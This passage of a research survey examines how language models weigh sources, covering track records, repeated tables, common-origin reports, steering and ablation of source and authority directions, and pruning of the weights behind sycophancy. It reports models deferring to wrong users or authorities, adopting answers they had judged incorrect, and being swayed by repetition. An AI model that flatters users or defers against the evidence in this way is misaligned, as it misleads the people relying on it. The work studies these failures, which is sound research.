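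The clearest test of whether models use a track record comes from Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, who gave 13 models 500 fictional scenarios. In one, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The prompt describes eight earlier cases in which a trusted check showed whether each observer was right. One observer was right in seven of the eight and the other in four. The researchers then swap the two records, leaving the current reports as they are, and measure

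effect of the swap = P(chooses B | B's observer has the better record) − P(chooses B | A's observer has the better record).

In separate conversations, they ask the model which observer has the better record. The table shows the results for nine models on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios. The last column shows the effect of moving a passage earlier or later in the prompt, a change that provides no evidence. A negative number means the model favored the answer in the later passage.

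| | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of text order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
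| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B identified the better observer 99.5 percent of the time, but the swap never changed its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better observer every time and always reversed its choice after the swap.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much the swap should matter. With two possible answers, an observer who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one who is right half the time has a ratio of 1. A reader with no other evidence should give the better observer's answer a probability of 7/8. Because eight cases are a small sample, she could instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to each record. This would lower the probability from 0.875 to 0.80. With either estimate, she should change her answer when the records are swapped.

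However, the scenarios also include a trusted record that gives one of the two values for an earlier time, and the observers' current evidence only partly identifies the object. A reader who thought it very unlikely that the binder had moved could keep the earlier value after either report. The swap may also have changed a model's probabilities without changing its choice. A zero therefore does not prove that a model ignored the records completely. But caution about the evidence cannot explain why Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by less than 1 point when the records changed and by 44 points when the order of the text changed.

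The recognition scores also have a weakness. When both observers had equally good records, Qwen3.8-27B almost never recognized this, whereas GPT-6 Sol did 99 percent of the time. Some of the Qwen models seem to have identified the better record without assessing either one precisely. Confusion about the records still doesn't explain the lack of an effect, because the effect remained 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer both before and after the swap.

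These results seem to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that models follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rises. This is probably because their prompts gave the accuracy as a single percentage, while a model in the binder scenario has to work it out from eight earlier cases. GPT-5.4 responded weakly in both kinds of test, as it also gave little weight to stated percentages in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment.

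Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap with logic puzzles, where models adopted solutions that they had rejected when asked to check them. They use *recruitment* to mean how much a model's own check influences its answer. A model's knowledge of a source's track record may also need to be recruited before it affects the model's answer. Asking a model only which source is better cannot show whether this happens.

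### Repetition against credibility

Repetition can make people more likely to believe a claim even when its source is unreliable. Schuster and colleagues tested whether it could also overturn the way their models ranked sources. They gave the models a government agency's table and a conflicting value from social media users, then increased the support for the users' value in different ways. The table below gives the average shift in the models' source preference, compared with when a single user provided a single table.

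| Support for the users' value | Average shift (points) | How a careful reader should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 | Give the value somewhat more weight |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 | Respond as if each user had posted a copy |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 | Ignore the second copy |

Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models favored the users' value over the agency's. When two users shared one table, the models favored the agency's value. Comparing the rows suggests that a second user added about 4 to 6 points and a second copy of the same text added about 28 to 30. The models responded mostly to how often the words appeared and hardly at all to how many sources supported them.

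When each table appeared once, all the models preferred a table from a named source to one with no source, but repeating the unattributed table usually reversed this preference. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so the named source still had some influence.

### Reports with a common origin

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models notice when two messages have a common origin. They increased the support for one answer in steps. A messenger passes on an observation, then repeats it. Next, a second messenger passes on the same observation in place of the repetition. Finally, the second messenger passes on a separate observation. The prompt states which observation each message comes from. Each column of the table gives the change caused by one step, in percentage points.

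| | The messenger repeats the report | A second messenger passes on the same observation | The second messenger passes on a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

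For a careful reader, the first two columns would show no change and the third would show an increase. GPT-5.4 came very close to this pattern, although it had made almost no use of the observers' track records. Claude Opus 4.7 did less well because the repetition and the second messenger together influenced it as much as a separate observation. GPT-6 Sol made the best use of track records, but the repetition made it less likely to choose the reported answer, which is hard to justify.

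Most of these models therefore resisted repetition far better than the ones that read repeated tables. They are mostly newer, but the prompts also made the task easier by stating the origin of each message, whereas a web page that copies another rarely says so. The repetition was also a single message rather than a whole table of facts.

In another arrangement of the scenarios, where both observers agreed and had equally good records, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by only 0.7 points when the reports came from separate observations. This may not be a fault, because the observers' records almost completely determined its choices there, and two separate observations provide no more evidence than one if both observers are right only half the time.

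### When counting each source once is a mistake

Developers sometimes tell a model to count each source only once. This is right if a source's later reports are copies of its first, but several separate observations from one source provide more evidence than a single observation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how much this instruction hurts performance on problems that have an exact answer.

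In their problems, two sources each report three times on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. The researchers vary how closely a source's errors go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (the reports are copies). A single report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If three reports from one source agree, they are worth this many independent reports:

| Dependence between a source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability after them, starting from 0.50 |
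|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A reader who counts the source once always stops at a probability of 0.65, and so discards evidence unless the reports are copies. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count the source once exactly in all 744 problems, which raised their average squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044. This increase is almost exactly the error that the rule produces, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect.

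GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 of the same 744 problems, yet its error fell by 0.014. The instruction increased Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by the same amount when they were copies. To judge such an instruction, a developer therefore has to know how well the model did without it, and can't rely on whether the model obeys it.

The prompts in this experiment stated how reliable the reports were and how much they depended on each other, which ordinary documents do not do. The results show that the best models can combine dependent reports correctly when given these figures, but not that they can detect copying themselves. Kawada and Kellis gave their models no such figures. They found that successive reports had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The order of the reports also mattered, as expected from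 the low weight the models gave to their own earlier opinions.

### Instructions that improve discernment

Schuster and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to tell the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let repetition influence the choice. This reduced the effect of repetition, but it restored the original ranking of sources only in the largest Llama model.

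Ashkinaze and colleagues compared four additions to their prompt:

- Asking the model to rate the site's reliability first, and to update more for reliable sites, raised source discernment. The correlation was still only 0.089.
- Describing the task as Bayesian updating, with the site's reliability as the strength of the evidence, also raised source discernment. But the models changed their answers too much and gave up more correct ones.
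- Asking the model to decide first whether its original answer was correct helped it keep correct answers.
- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the two measures of truth discernment.

None of these instructions solves every problem. The Bayesian instruction, for instance, told models to update significantly for highly reliable sources but didn't mention how confident the models already were.

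Restating the evidence and adding a rule for using it produced larger gains. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three Qwen models by inserting text just before the final question. The table shows, in percentage points, how much swapping the observers' records then changed the models' choices across all 500 scenarios.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
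| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant structure of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organized by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organized facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and it did not favor either answer. Restating the facts made both 27-billion-parameter models more responsive to the records, and the rule had an even larger effect. Organizing the same facts by source made little difference. Restating the facts also reduced Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to the order of the text from 42 points to 7.

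The rule made the smallest model more responsive to whether reports had separate origins, but it did not change the model's response to the records. In another test, Qwen3.8-27B's choices still changed by 0 points after a swap when the prompt included the exact number of correct reports. Restatement therefore doesn't work for every model that can recognize the better record.

These instructions also included accurate facts about the sources and a rule listing the exact features the experimenters varied, advantages that are often missing in practice. If an untrustworthy page supplied its own track record, a model that had learned to rely on such records might be easier to mislead.

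### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of repetition by training. They made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, called the student, and left the original, called the teacher, unchanged. The student learns to give the same probabilities as the teacher in two situations. In the first, both models read a prompt in which each table appears once. In the second, the student reads a version with one table repeated, while the teacher still reads the version without repetition. Training minimizes

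loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, single ‖ student, single) + 0.8 × D(teacher, single ‖ student, repeated).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, and the second penalizes any change caused by the repetition. The last 200 training steps used only the first term.

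The training examples used newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users, with entities the student had not seen. The researchers combined the training with a prompt that told the model to assess its sources. In conflicts between a government table and one with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the student kept 72.5 percent of it.

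For government agencies versus social media users, training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points. Before training, the model preferred the agency by 3.4 points, but a repeated table made it prefer the user by about 30. After training, it preferred the agency by 9.1 points, and repetition reduced that preference to about 2.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to resist repetition without losing its preferences between sources, and that the skill carries over to new kinds of source. But the researchers trained only one small model, on exact copies in identical tables, and software could remove such copies before the model reads them. On the web, copies are often paraphrased or mixed with new information, and a model that learned to discount everything that sounds familiar would also discount agreement between independent sources. The training also only preserves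 the model's existing preferences, so a model that trusted popular sites more than reliable ones would continue to do so.

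## Experiments inside the model: where source cues act

A source cue can change a model's answer, but the answer alone doesn't show how. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for traces of the cue in its internal calculations, alter those traces, and see whether the answer changes.

### Directions, probes and interventions

For each token a model processes, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. An activation direction is a fixed list of the same length that represents a pattern in the activations. To measure how strongly the activations h match a direction v, researchers calculate h·v by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

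Researchers can find a direction for a source cue with the method Fein and colleagues used for hedges. They subtract the average activations without the cue from the average activations with it, and usually scale the result to a length of 1.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from the activations. A linear probe computes h·v, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. If a probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

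To test for use, researchers change the activations while the model is running. They can add a direction, which is called steering, or remove it with the formula

h′ = h − a(h·v)v.

The formula measures how much of v the activations contain and subtracts that amount if a is 1, or part of it if a is smaller. For example, if h is (5, 10) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 11. Subtracting 11 times v leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along v. If the model's answer changes, and removing a random direction does not have the same effect, v probably helped cause the original answer.

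### Truth probes and reported claims

Several groups have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also work on statements joined by *and* or *or*. It is less clear how such a probe should classify *The minister said that the plant will close*, since that sentence can be true even if the plant stays open.

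An experimenter could separate the two by showing a model a page from an atlas, followed by the sentence *The atlas says that London is the capital of France*. A probe that responds to the claim about London should give a low reading whatever is on the page, while one that responds to the whole sentence should give a high reading if the page contains that claim. Nobody seems to have published this test with named sources.

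Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment, in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise labeled correct or incorrect, such as a picture's description as four children playing in water, and then a related statement, such as that the children are wet. If the model accepts the label, changing it to *incorrect* should weaken or reverse the premise's effect on the probe's reading for the second statement. If the model instead relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, the label should make no difference.

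The probes generally responded to the premises, but often also to premises that should have had no effect. Moving the activations for a premise along the truth direction also changed the probe's reading for the statement after it, which suggests the direction plays a part in the inference. But Schouten and colleagues deliberately left out named people, so the experiment can't show whether a claim has less effect when somebody else makes it.

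There is better evidence that models represent other people's beliefs separately from the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes could read both a story character's belief and the facts of the story from a model's activations, although they generally read the facts better. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates falsehoods people believed in a past era from falsehoods they didn't believe, and the probe's direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction. A model could therefore represent what a source believes without treating it as true. However, the stories in the first paper state what really happened, and someone who reads *experts say* usually doesn't know whether the claim is true.

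A truth probe may also pick up something other than truth, such as what most people believe or what a person in the text would believe. Schouten and colleagues note that earlier critics raised this problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and that a more general truth direction appears only in the middle layers.

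Alternatively, the probe may be reading the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe trained only on truthful answers can't distinguish the correct answer from the model's output, because the two always match in its training data. When the model had to give false answers, such probes still read the truth in the middle layers, but their readings reversed in later layers.

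Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to recognize Qwen2.5-7B's correct first answers to trivia questions, then applied it unchanged as the conversation continued. On 80 questions, the model repeated a wrong answer when the user asked again, and the probe's reading rose on 79 of them. The reading also tended to rise when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. The probe therefore seemed to track whichever answer the model settled on. This pattern did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

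A truth probe's readings can also change a lot within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's representations of factual questions shifted during a conversation about chakras, and partly shifted back after the model criticized its earlier replies. So if a probe's reading rises after *according to the World Factbook*, the model may have accepted the claim or may only be preparing to repeat it.

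### Source and user directions

Kumar and Chopra read activations and also removed directions from them. They computed a source direction from prompts in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer, and a user direction from prompts in which a self-described expert user endorsed the same answer. As a control, they used an assistant direction, which represents the model's usual assistant persona. The table shows how removing each direction changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

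| Model | Direction removed | After a wrong source | After a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
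| | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing a direction mainly reduced agreement with the speaker it came from. Removing the source direction in GPT-OSS slightly increased agreement with users, so the fact that this agreement started lower and had less room to fall doesn't explain the result.

OLMo-3.1 only partly fits this description. Removing the source direction reduced agreement with sources the most, but it also reduced agreement with users by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. Removing the user direction had no effect on agreement with sources.

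In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with sources as much as removing the source direction did. Kumar and Chopra therefore excluded this model from their conclusion about sources and users.

They also ran a stricter test on the three other models. They took the difference between the source and user activations, removed the part the two cues shared, and added the rest to the activations for the words that introduced the speaker. Pushing a source prompt toward the user side removed 55 to 61 percent of the gap between agreement with sources and agreement with users. Pushing a user prompt toward the source side increased agreement. The researchers fixed the strength of the push beforehand and tested it on 512 new questions per model, keeping the prompt text the same.

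This is good evidence that the models use some internal signal that distinguishes the two speakers. But as in the behavioral test with the same wording, only the source was a verified expert, so the signal could represent expertise instead of who is speaking.

### Adding an authority direction

Kumar and Chopra also computed an authority direction by comparing prompts with and without a source's endorsement, averaging over endorsements of right and wrong answers. They added this direction to prompts that mentioned no source. At the strongest settings, the models switched from a right answer to the wrong one on 58.8 percent of questions in OLMo-3.1, 32.7 percent in GPT-OSS, 19.0 percent in OLMo-2 and 16.1 percent in Qwen3.5. Random directions changed the results by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

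The authority direction therefore affects these models' answers, but it's less clear that adding it has the same effect as a source endorsing an answer. The direction comes from endorsements of both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't indicate which answer a source prefers. Adding it might have lowered the models' confidence in the right answer rather than making them follow an imaginary source.

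Gemma-4 was an exception, although it often followed verified sources to wrong answers. Adding the authority direction changed only 10.6 percent of its answers at the strongest setting, and 1.7 percent in a repeat run. Removing the direction reduced wrong answers after a misleading source only slightly, from 58.7 to 55.8 percent. The activations moved further along the direction as the source's wording became more authoritative, so the direction seems to represent the endorsement without controlling whether Gemma follows it. Gemma may use a more complicated pattern, or one at a layer or token that the researchers didn't test.

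In the other four models, removing the authority direction reduced the effect of misleading sources. Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers after such sources fell from 42.7 to 5.2 percent, and GPT-OSS's fell from 59.9 to 44.0 percent. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still learn from correct sources.

### An expertise vector made from writing style

Mammen and colleagues built a similar direction from text that mentions no source. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions in each of three fields, in styles ranging from an expert's to a beginner's. For science questions, they subtracted the average activations for answers in a high-school student's style from the average for answers in a professor's style. They call the result an expertise vector.

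Subtracting this vector made models less likely to follow a physician who endorsed a wrong answer to a medical exam question, and brought their accuracy back toward what it was without an endorsement. Adding it made speakers with low credentials more persuasive. The vector worked best in roughly the middle third of the layers, although the researchers did not test the layers systematically.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that models represent expertise in a way that covers both writing style and job titles. This is possible, but the professor's answers were also more formal and technical, so the vector may represent expertise, formality or technical language. The researchers report no comparison with a random direction. They also showed the recovery in accuracy only for wrong endorsements, where a model that ignored every physician would have recovered too.

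A later study by Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen complicates the result. As Kumar and Chopra summarize it, the change in activations that an authority caused on a particular medical question could often reproduce the changed answer, but the average change across many questions had little effect. Models' response to authority may therefore depend partly on the question, so no single direction could capture it.

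### Pruning the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues intervened on the weights instead of the activations. They collected 512 examples in which a model gave way to a mistaken or doubtful user, and estimated how much each weight contributed to this. If ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable, then setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

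−w × ∂ℓ/∂w.

A large positive value means that removing the weight would make the sycophantic answer less probable. The researchers left the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers unchanged, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

On new questions, pruning reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B deferred to the user from 57.4 to 37.5 percent, and how often Qwen2.5-7B did so from 51.3 to 29.4 percent. Pruning 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The next table shows how much a suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer before and after the targeted pruning. The 512 examples included only incorrect suggestions, all from the user.

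| Suggested answer | From the user | From a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right answer | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answer | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

The pruned models responded less to all sources, including reliable ones that were right. Llama's response to correct suggestions from reliable sources fell by 53 percent, while its response to wrong ones fell by only 40 percent. For Qwen, the drops were 25 and 36 percent, respectively.

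After pruning, the models could still work out the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples, so the pruning had not simply damaged their ability to use a prompt. Most of their scores on general tests also changed little. The largest drop on the knowledge tests was in Qwen's MMLU score, which fell from 67.9 to 64.3 percent.

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection of 1,000 weights using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. Of these weights, 38.8 percent in Llama and 30.2 percent in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. For comparison, two sycophancy sets selected with different examples overlapped by 84.7 percent in Llama and 69.9 percent in Qwen. The overlap with weights for recalling trivia was 1 percent or less. The two kinds of deference therefore seem to share some, but not all, weights.

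### Shared weights and separate directions

Kumar and Chopra conclude that models process endorsements from sources and users differently, while Shapira and colleagues conclude that both belong to one general process of updating. The source and user directions are very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 in Qwen3.5, 0.90 in OLMo-3.1 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

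An invented example shows how both conclusions could be right. Suppose that any endorsement adds 10 units of a general signal that someone has backed an answer. An endorsement from a source also adds 2 units of a speaker signal, and one from a user subtracts 2. The cosine similarity of (10, 2) and (10, −2) is 0.92. Removing the source direction from a source prompt eliminates both signals. Removing it from a user prompt leaves (0.8, −3.8), so the general signal nearly disappears but the speaker signal becomes stronger.

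If later layers added the two signals in fixed proportions and favored sources over users, the user would lose over 90% of their influence. This did not happen in Qwen3.5 or GPT-OSS. The later layers might instead have one group of units that responds to a positive speaker signal and another that responds to a negative one. Removing the source direction would then silence only the group for sources. If both groups relied on the same weights to promote the suggested answer, pruning those weights would weaken the influence of both speakers.

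Nobody has shown that models contain such groups, but Kumar and Chopra found other signs of a shared component. Adding the authority direction, which came only from source prompts, also made some models give in to a user who kept repeating a false assumption. At the strongest settings, the share of conversations where the model gave in rose from 39 to 91 percent in GPT-OSS and from 45 to 63 percent in Qwen3.5. The smaller increases in the other models could have been due to chance.

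The two studies also tested different distinctions. Kumar and Chopra separated one speaker from another, while Shapira and colleagues tried to separate harmful updates from useful ones and largely failed. A model could process sources and users differently and still handle right and wrong claims from the same source in the same way, and it would have to if it couldn't tell which claims were right.

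Kumar and Chopra tested models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, while the pruning experiment used models with 7 or 8 billion. The best way to settle the question would be to prune weights and remove directions in the same model, then test it with right and wrong suggestions from both users and sources.

### Checks that do not govern the answer

Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted solutions to logic puzzles that the same models had rejected when asked to check them, although the source should matter less when a model can check a suggestion for itself. To study how a check could fail to affect an answer, the researchers looked inside smaller models solving arithmetic problems.

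Some of the wrong numbers in these problems passed a quick check because they had the same last digit as the right answer. If the right answer is 127, for example, 137 passes and 138 fails. A probe could distinguish wrong numbers that passed from those that failed using the activations of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It scored 0.84 on Llama and 0.75 on Gemma, compared with about 0.47 with shuffled labels.

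Kawada and Kellis then steered the models along this direction. In Gemma, steering this way moved the preference for the suggested number 4.3 times as far as steering along a random direction of the same size on one set of problems, and 7.5 times as far on another. Gemma's acceptance of the suggested numbers rose from 37 to 53 percent. In Llama, the direction had less effect than the random one and little effect at any layer.

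The probe thus scored higher in the model where the direction had no effect. Decoding shows that a simple classifier can extract information from the activations, but not that the model uses that information, or uses it in the same form as the classifier. Steering has limits too, since Llama might combine the information with something else in a way that a push along one direction wouldn't reveal. Checking a last digit is only a small part of checking an answer.

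To find when a suggestion takes effect, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a run that showed a different number. In the earlier layers, the answer depended mostly on activations at the position of the suggested number, and in the later layers, on those at the position where the model writes its answer. This shift came 79 percent of the way through the network in Llama and 81 percent in Qwen3-8B. In seven models, stopping later positions from reading the suggested number in the layers about 62 to 88 percent of the way through the network removed 39 to 71 percent of the number's effect.

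In one model, Qwen3.5, Kumar and Chopra's interventions worked much earlier, at layer 5. Both results can hold, because a model can represent who is speaking long before it computes an answer. The late stage that Kawada and Kellis found is where a suggested number enters the answer to an arithmetic problem. They did not trace the logic puzzles in the same way, so it is still unknown where a rejected solution gets past the model's own check. On systems of equations, which have longer answers, blocking the suggestion's original position removed only 2.5 percent of the suggestion's effect in Llama, because the model could read later copies of it.

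Llama's acceptance of a proposed answer fell from 85.7 to 33.1 percent when the same number appeared in the same place but belonged to an unrelated problem. So Llama responded more to the number's role as a proposed answer than to its presence in the prompt. In Qwen, however, the unrelated number gained more than the proposed one.

Kawada and Kellis also compared Llama's judgment of a suggestion with the answer it gave. Before answering, Llama called the wrong suggestion correct in 58 of 60 problems, but it gave that suggestion as its answer in only 28. The researchers then replaced the activations in its later layers with ones from runs in which it had not adopted the suggestion. After this change, Llama adopted none of the 60 suggestions, but it still called 58 of them correct when asked before answering. When asked afterward, it called all 60 incorrect. Asking a model after it answers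 whether it believed a source may therefore reveal only which answer it gave.

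## Training experiments: what happens to the source when a claim is learned

A model answering a prompt that contains the words *according to Pravda* still has them in its context, but after training on the same words it has only its changed weights, which may encode the claim with its source, the claim alone, or neither.

Training a model to predict text does little to directly teach it to discount a bad source. To predict the rest of an article in a disreputable newspaper, the model has to learn what that newspaper prints, whether or not it is true. Knowing the source helps the model predict that article, but training will teach the model to use the source to assess whether a claim is true only if this also helps it predict other text. For example, if encyclopedias usually agree with one newspaper and contradict another, a model that absorbed more from the first would predict the encyclopedias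 better.

### Tags that prove reliable or unreliable

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether models learn in this way. They mainly used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained further in two stages.

The first stage used questions about famous people whose names the researchers had replaced with random aliases. A question might ask what *xyz* did, with the answer "Queen". A separate document defined the alias, as in *qwerty xyz Cleopatra*, where *qwerty* is a tag of random letters that stands for a source. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers about the alias they defined, while those with another tag never did and might name Socrates when the answers described somebody else. Neither tag meant anything beforehand,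 so the model could learn which was reliable only by comparing definitions with answers in separate documents.

In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. This time all the definitions were correct and there were no questions. When the researchers later asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. It predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had not just memorized one kind better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from each source even though no step of the training was designed to teach that.

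The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant" and show most of them in graphs averaged over 20 runs. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. But on the direct question, definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, so the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favor the reliable one. When the researchers combined the two training stages, the reliable tag did better than the new one, and they could not explain the difference.

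The model also responded to how reliable each tag was. A tag that was right only half the time had no effect of its own. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed that tag's occasional wrong definitions more strongly than the unreliable tag's correct ones. The source's track record outweighed the evidence about the particular alias, which the model had also seen in training.

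The effect was stronger in larger Pythia models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. Results were unclear for T5, which has a different design. Nobody seems to have repeated the two-stage experiment on a much larger model.

### How a tag could change learning

The explanation that Krasheninnikov and colleagues favor involves gradients. The gradient of a document is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how the model's loss on that document would change if the weight increased. In the simplest form of training, the model reads a definition and moves its weights a small step of size η against the definition's gradient. The loss on a related question then changes by approximately

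−η × (gradient of the definition · gradient of the question).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the model's answer to the question. If they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without answering the question any better.

After the first stage and before training on the new definitions, the researchers compared the gradients of those definitions with the gradients of the matching questions. The two were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag. This shows how the tag could affect learning, but it comes close to restating the result, since one would expect similar gradients wherever a definition helps with a question. It also doesn't explain why the first stage made them similar. One suggestion is that training on small batches of documents favors weights for which different documents have similar gradients.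 The effect weakened with larger batches, as one would expect if this were right, but the model's performance also got worse in general.

A model might instead store the source with each definition and look it up when answering. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias. With the usual word order, the probes could not detect which tag the definition had carried, or even whether the alias had been defined. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, but it suggests that the tag can affect how well the model learns a claim without leaving a usable record of where the claim came from. People can also retain a claim without its source, though in their case it is because they have forgotten the source.

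The same model treated the tags differently in another version of the experiment, where the researchers put each definition in the prompt, directly before the question. It learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and to ignore those with the unreliable one, including for aliases it had never seen.

### Invented news sources

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a related experiment with two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. They trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. The two sources described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

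| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave the TechNews description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Someone who knew that TechNews was right three times in four, and that BusinessNews was right whenever TechNews was wrong, should always choose the TechNews description. The model nearly always did. When the sources were equally reliable, it should have had no preference, and its 60 percent was close to an even split.

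These effects look much larger than those in the experiment with tags, but the answers were also easier to influence. Each chatbot had two competing descriptions, so even a slight preference for one source could decide the answer. The training data also included 40 examples of exactly the test task, and the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to act as the chatbot, following the more reliable source's description, their early results were inconclusive.

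### Web addresses on training text

Developers could give a model real source labels by putting the web address or domain of each page in front of its text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how such labels affect the amount of knowledge a model stores. They used invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the training text contained. Their measure is

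capacity ratio = bits of knowledge learned / number of parameters.

The birth date, birthplace, university and other details of one person come to about 47.6 bits. Small models could store about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and at least 1 bit per parameter when they saw it 100 times. Not counting the names, a model with 100 million parameters could therefore learn the details of about four million people if it saw each fact 1,000 times.

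Mixing in a large amount of junk text reduced how much useful knowledge the models stored. Adding a fixed label to every useful document, like a domain name such as *wikipedia.org*, made up for some of the loss. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, a document counted as useful if its subject came up often, not if it agreed with other documents. The model learned which documents contained facts worth storing, which is little evidence of whether it would discount a source that is often wrong.

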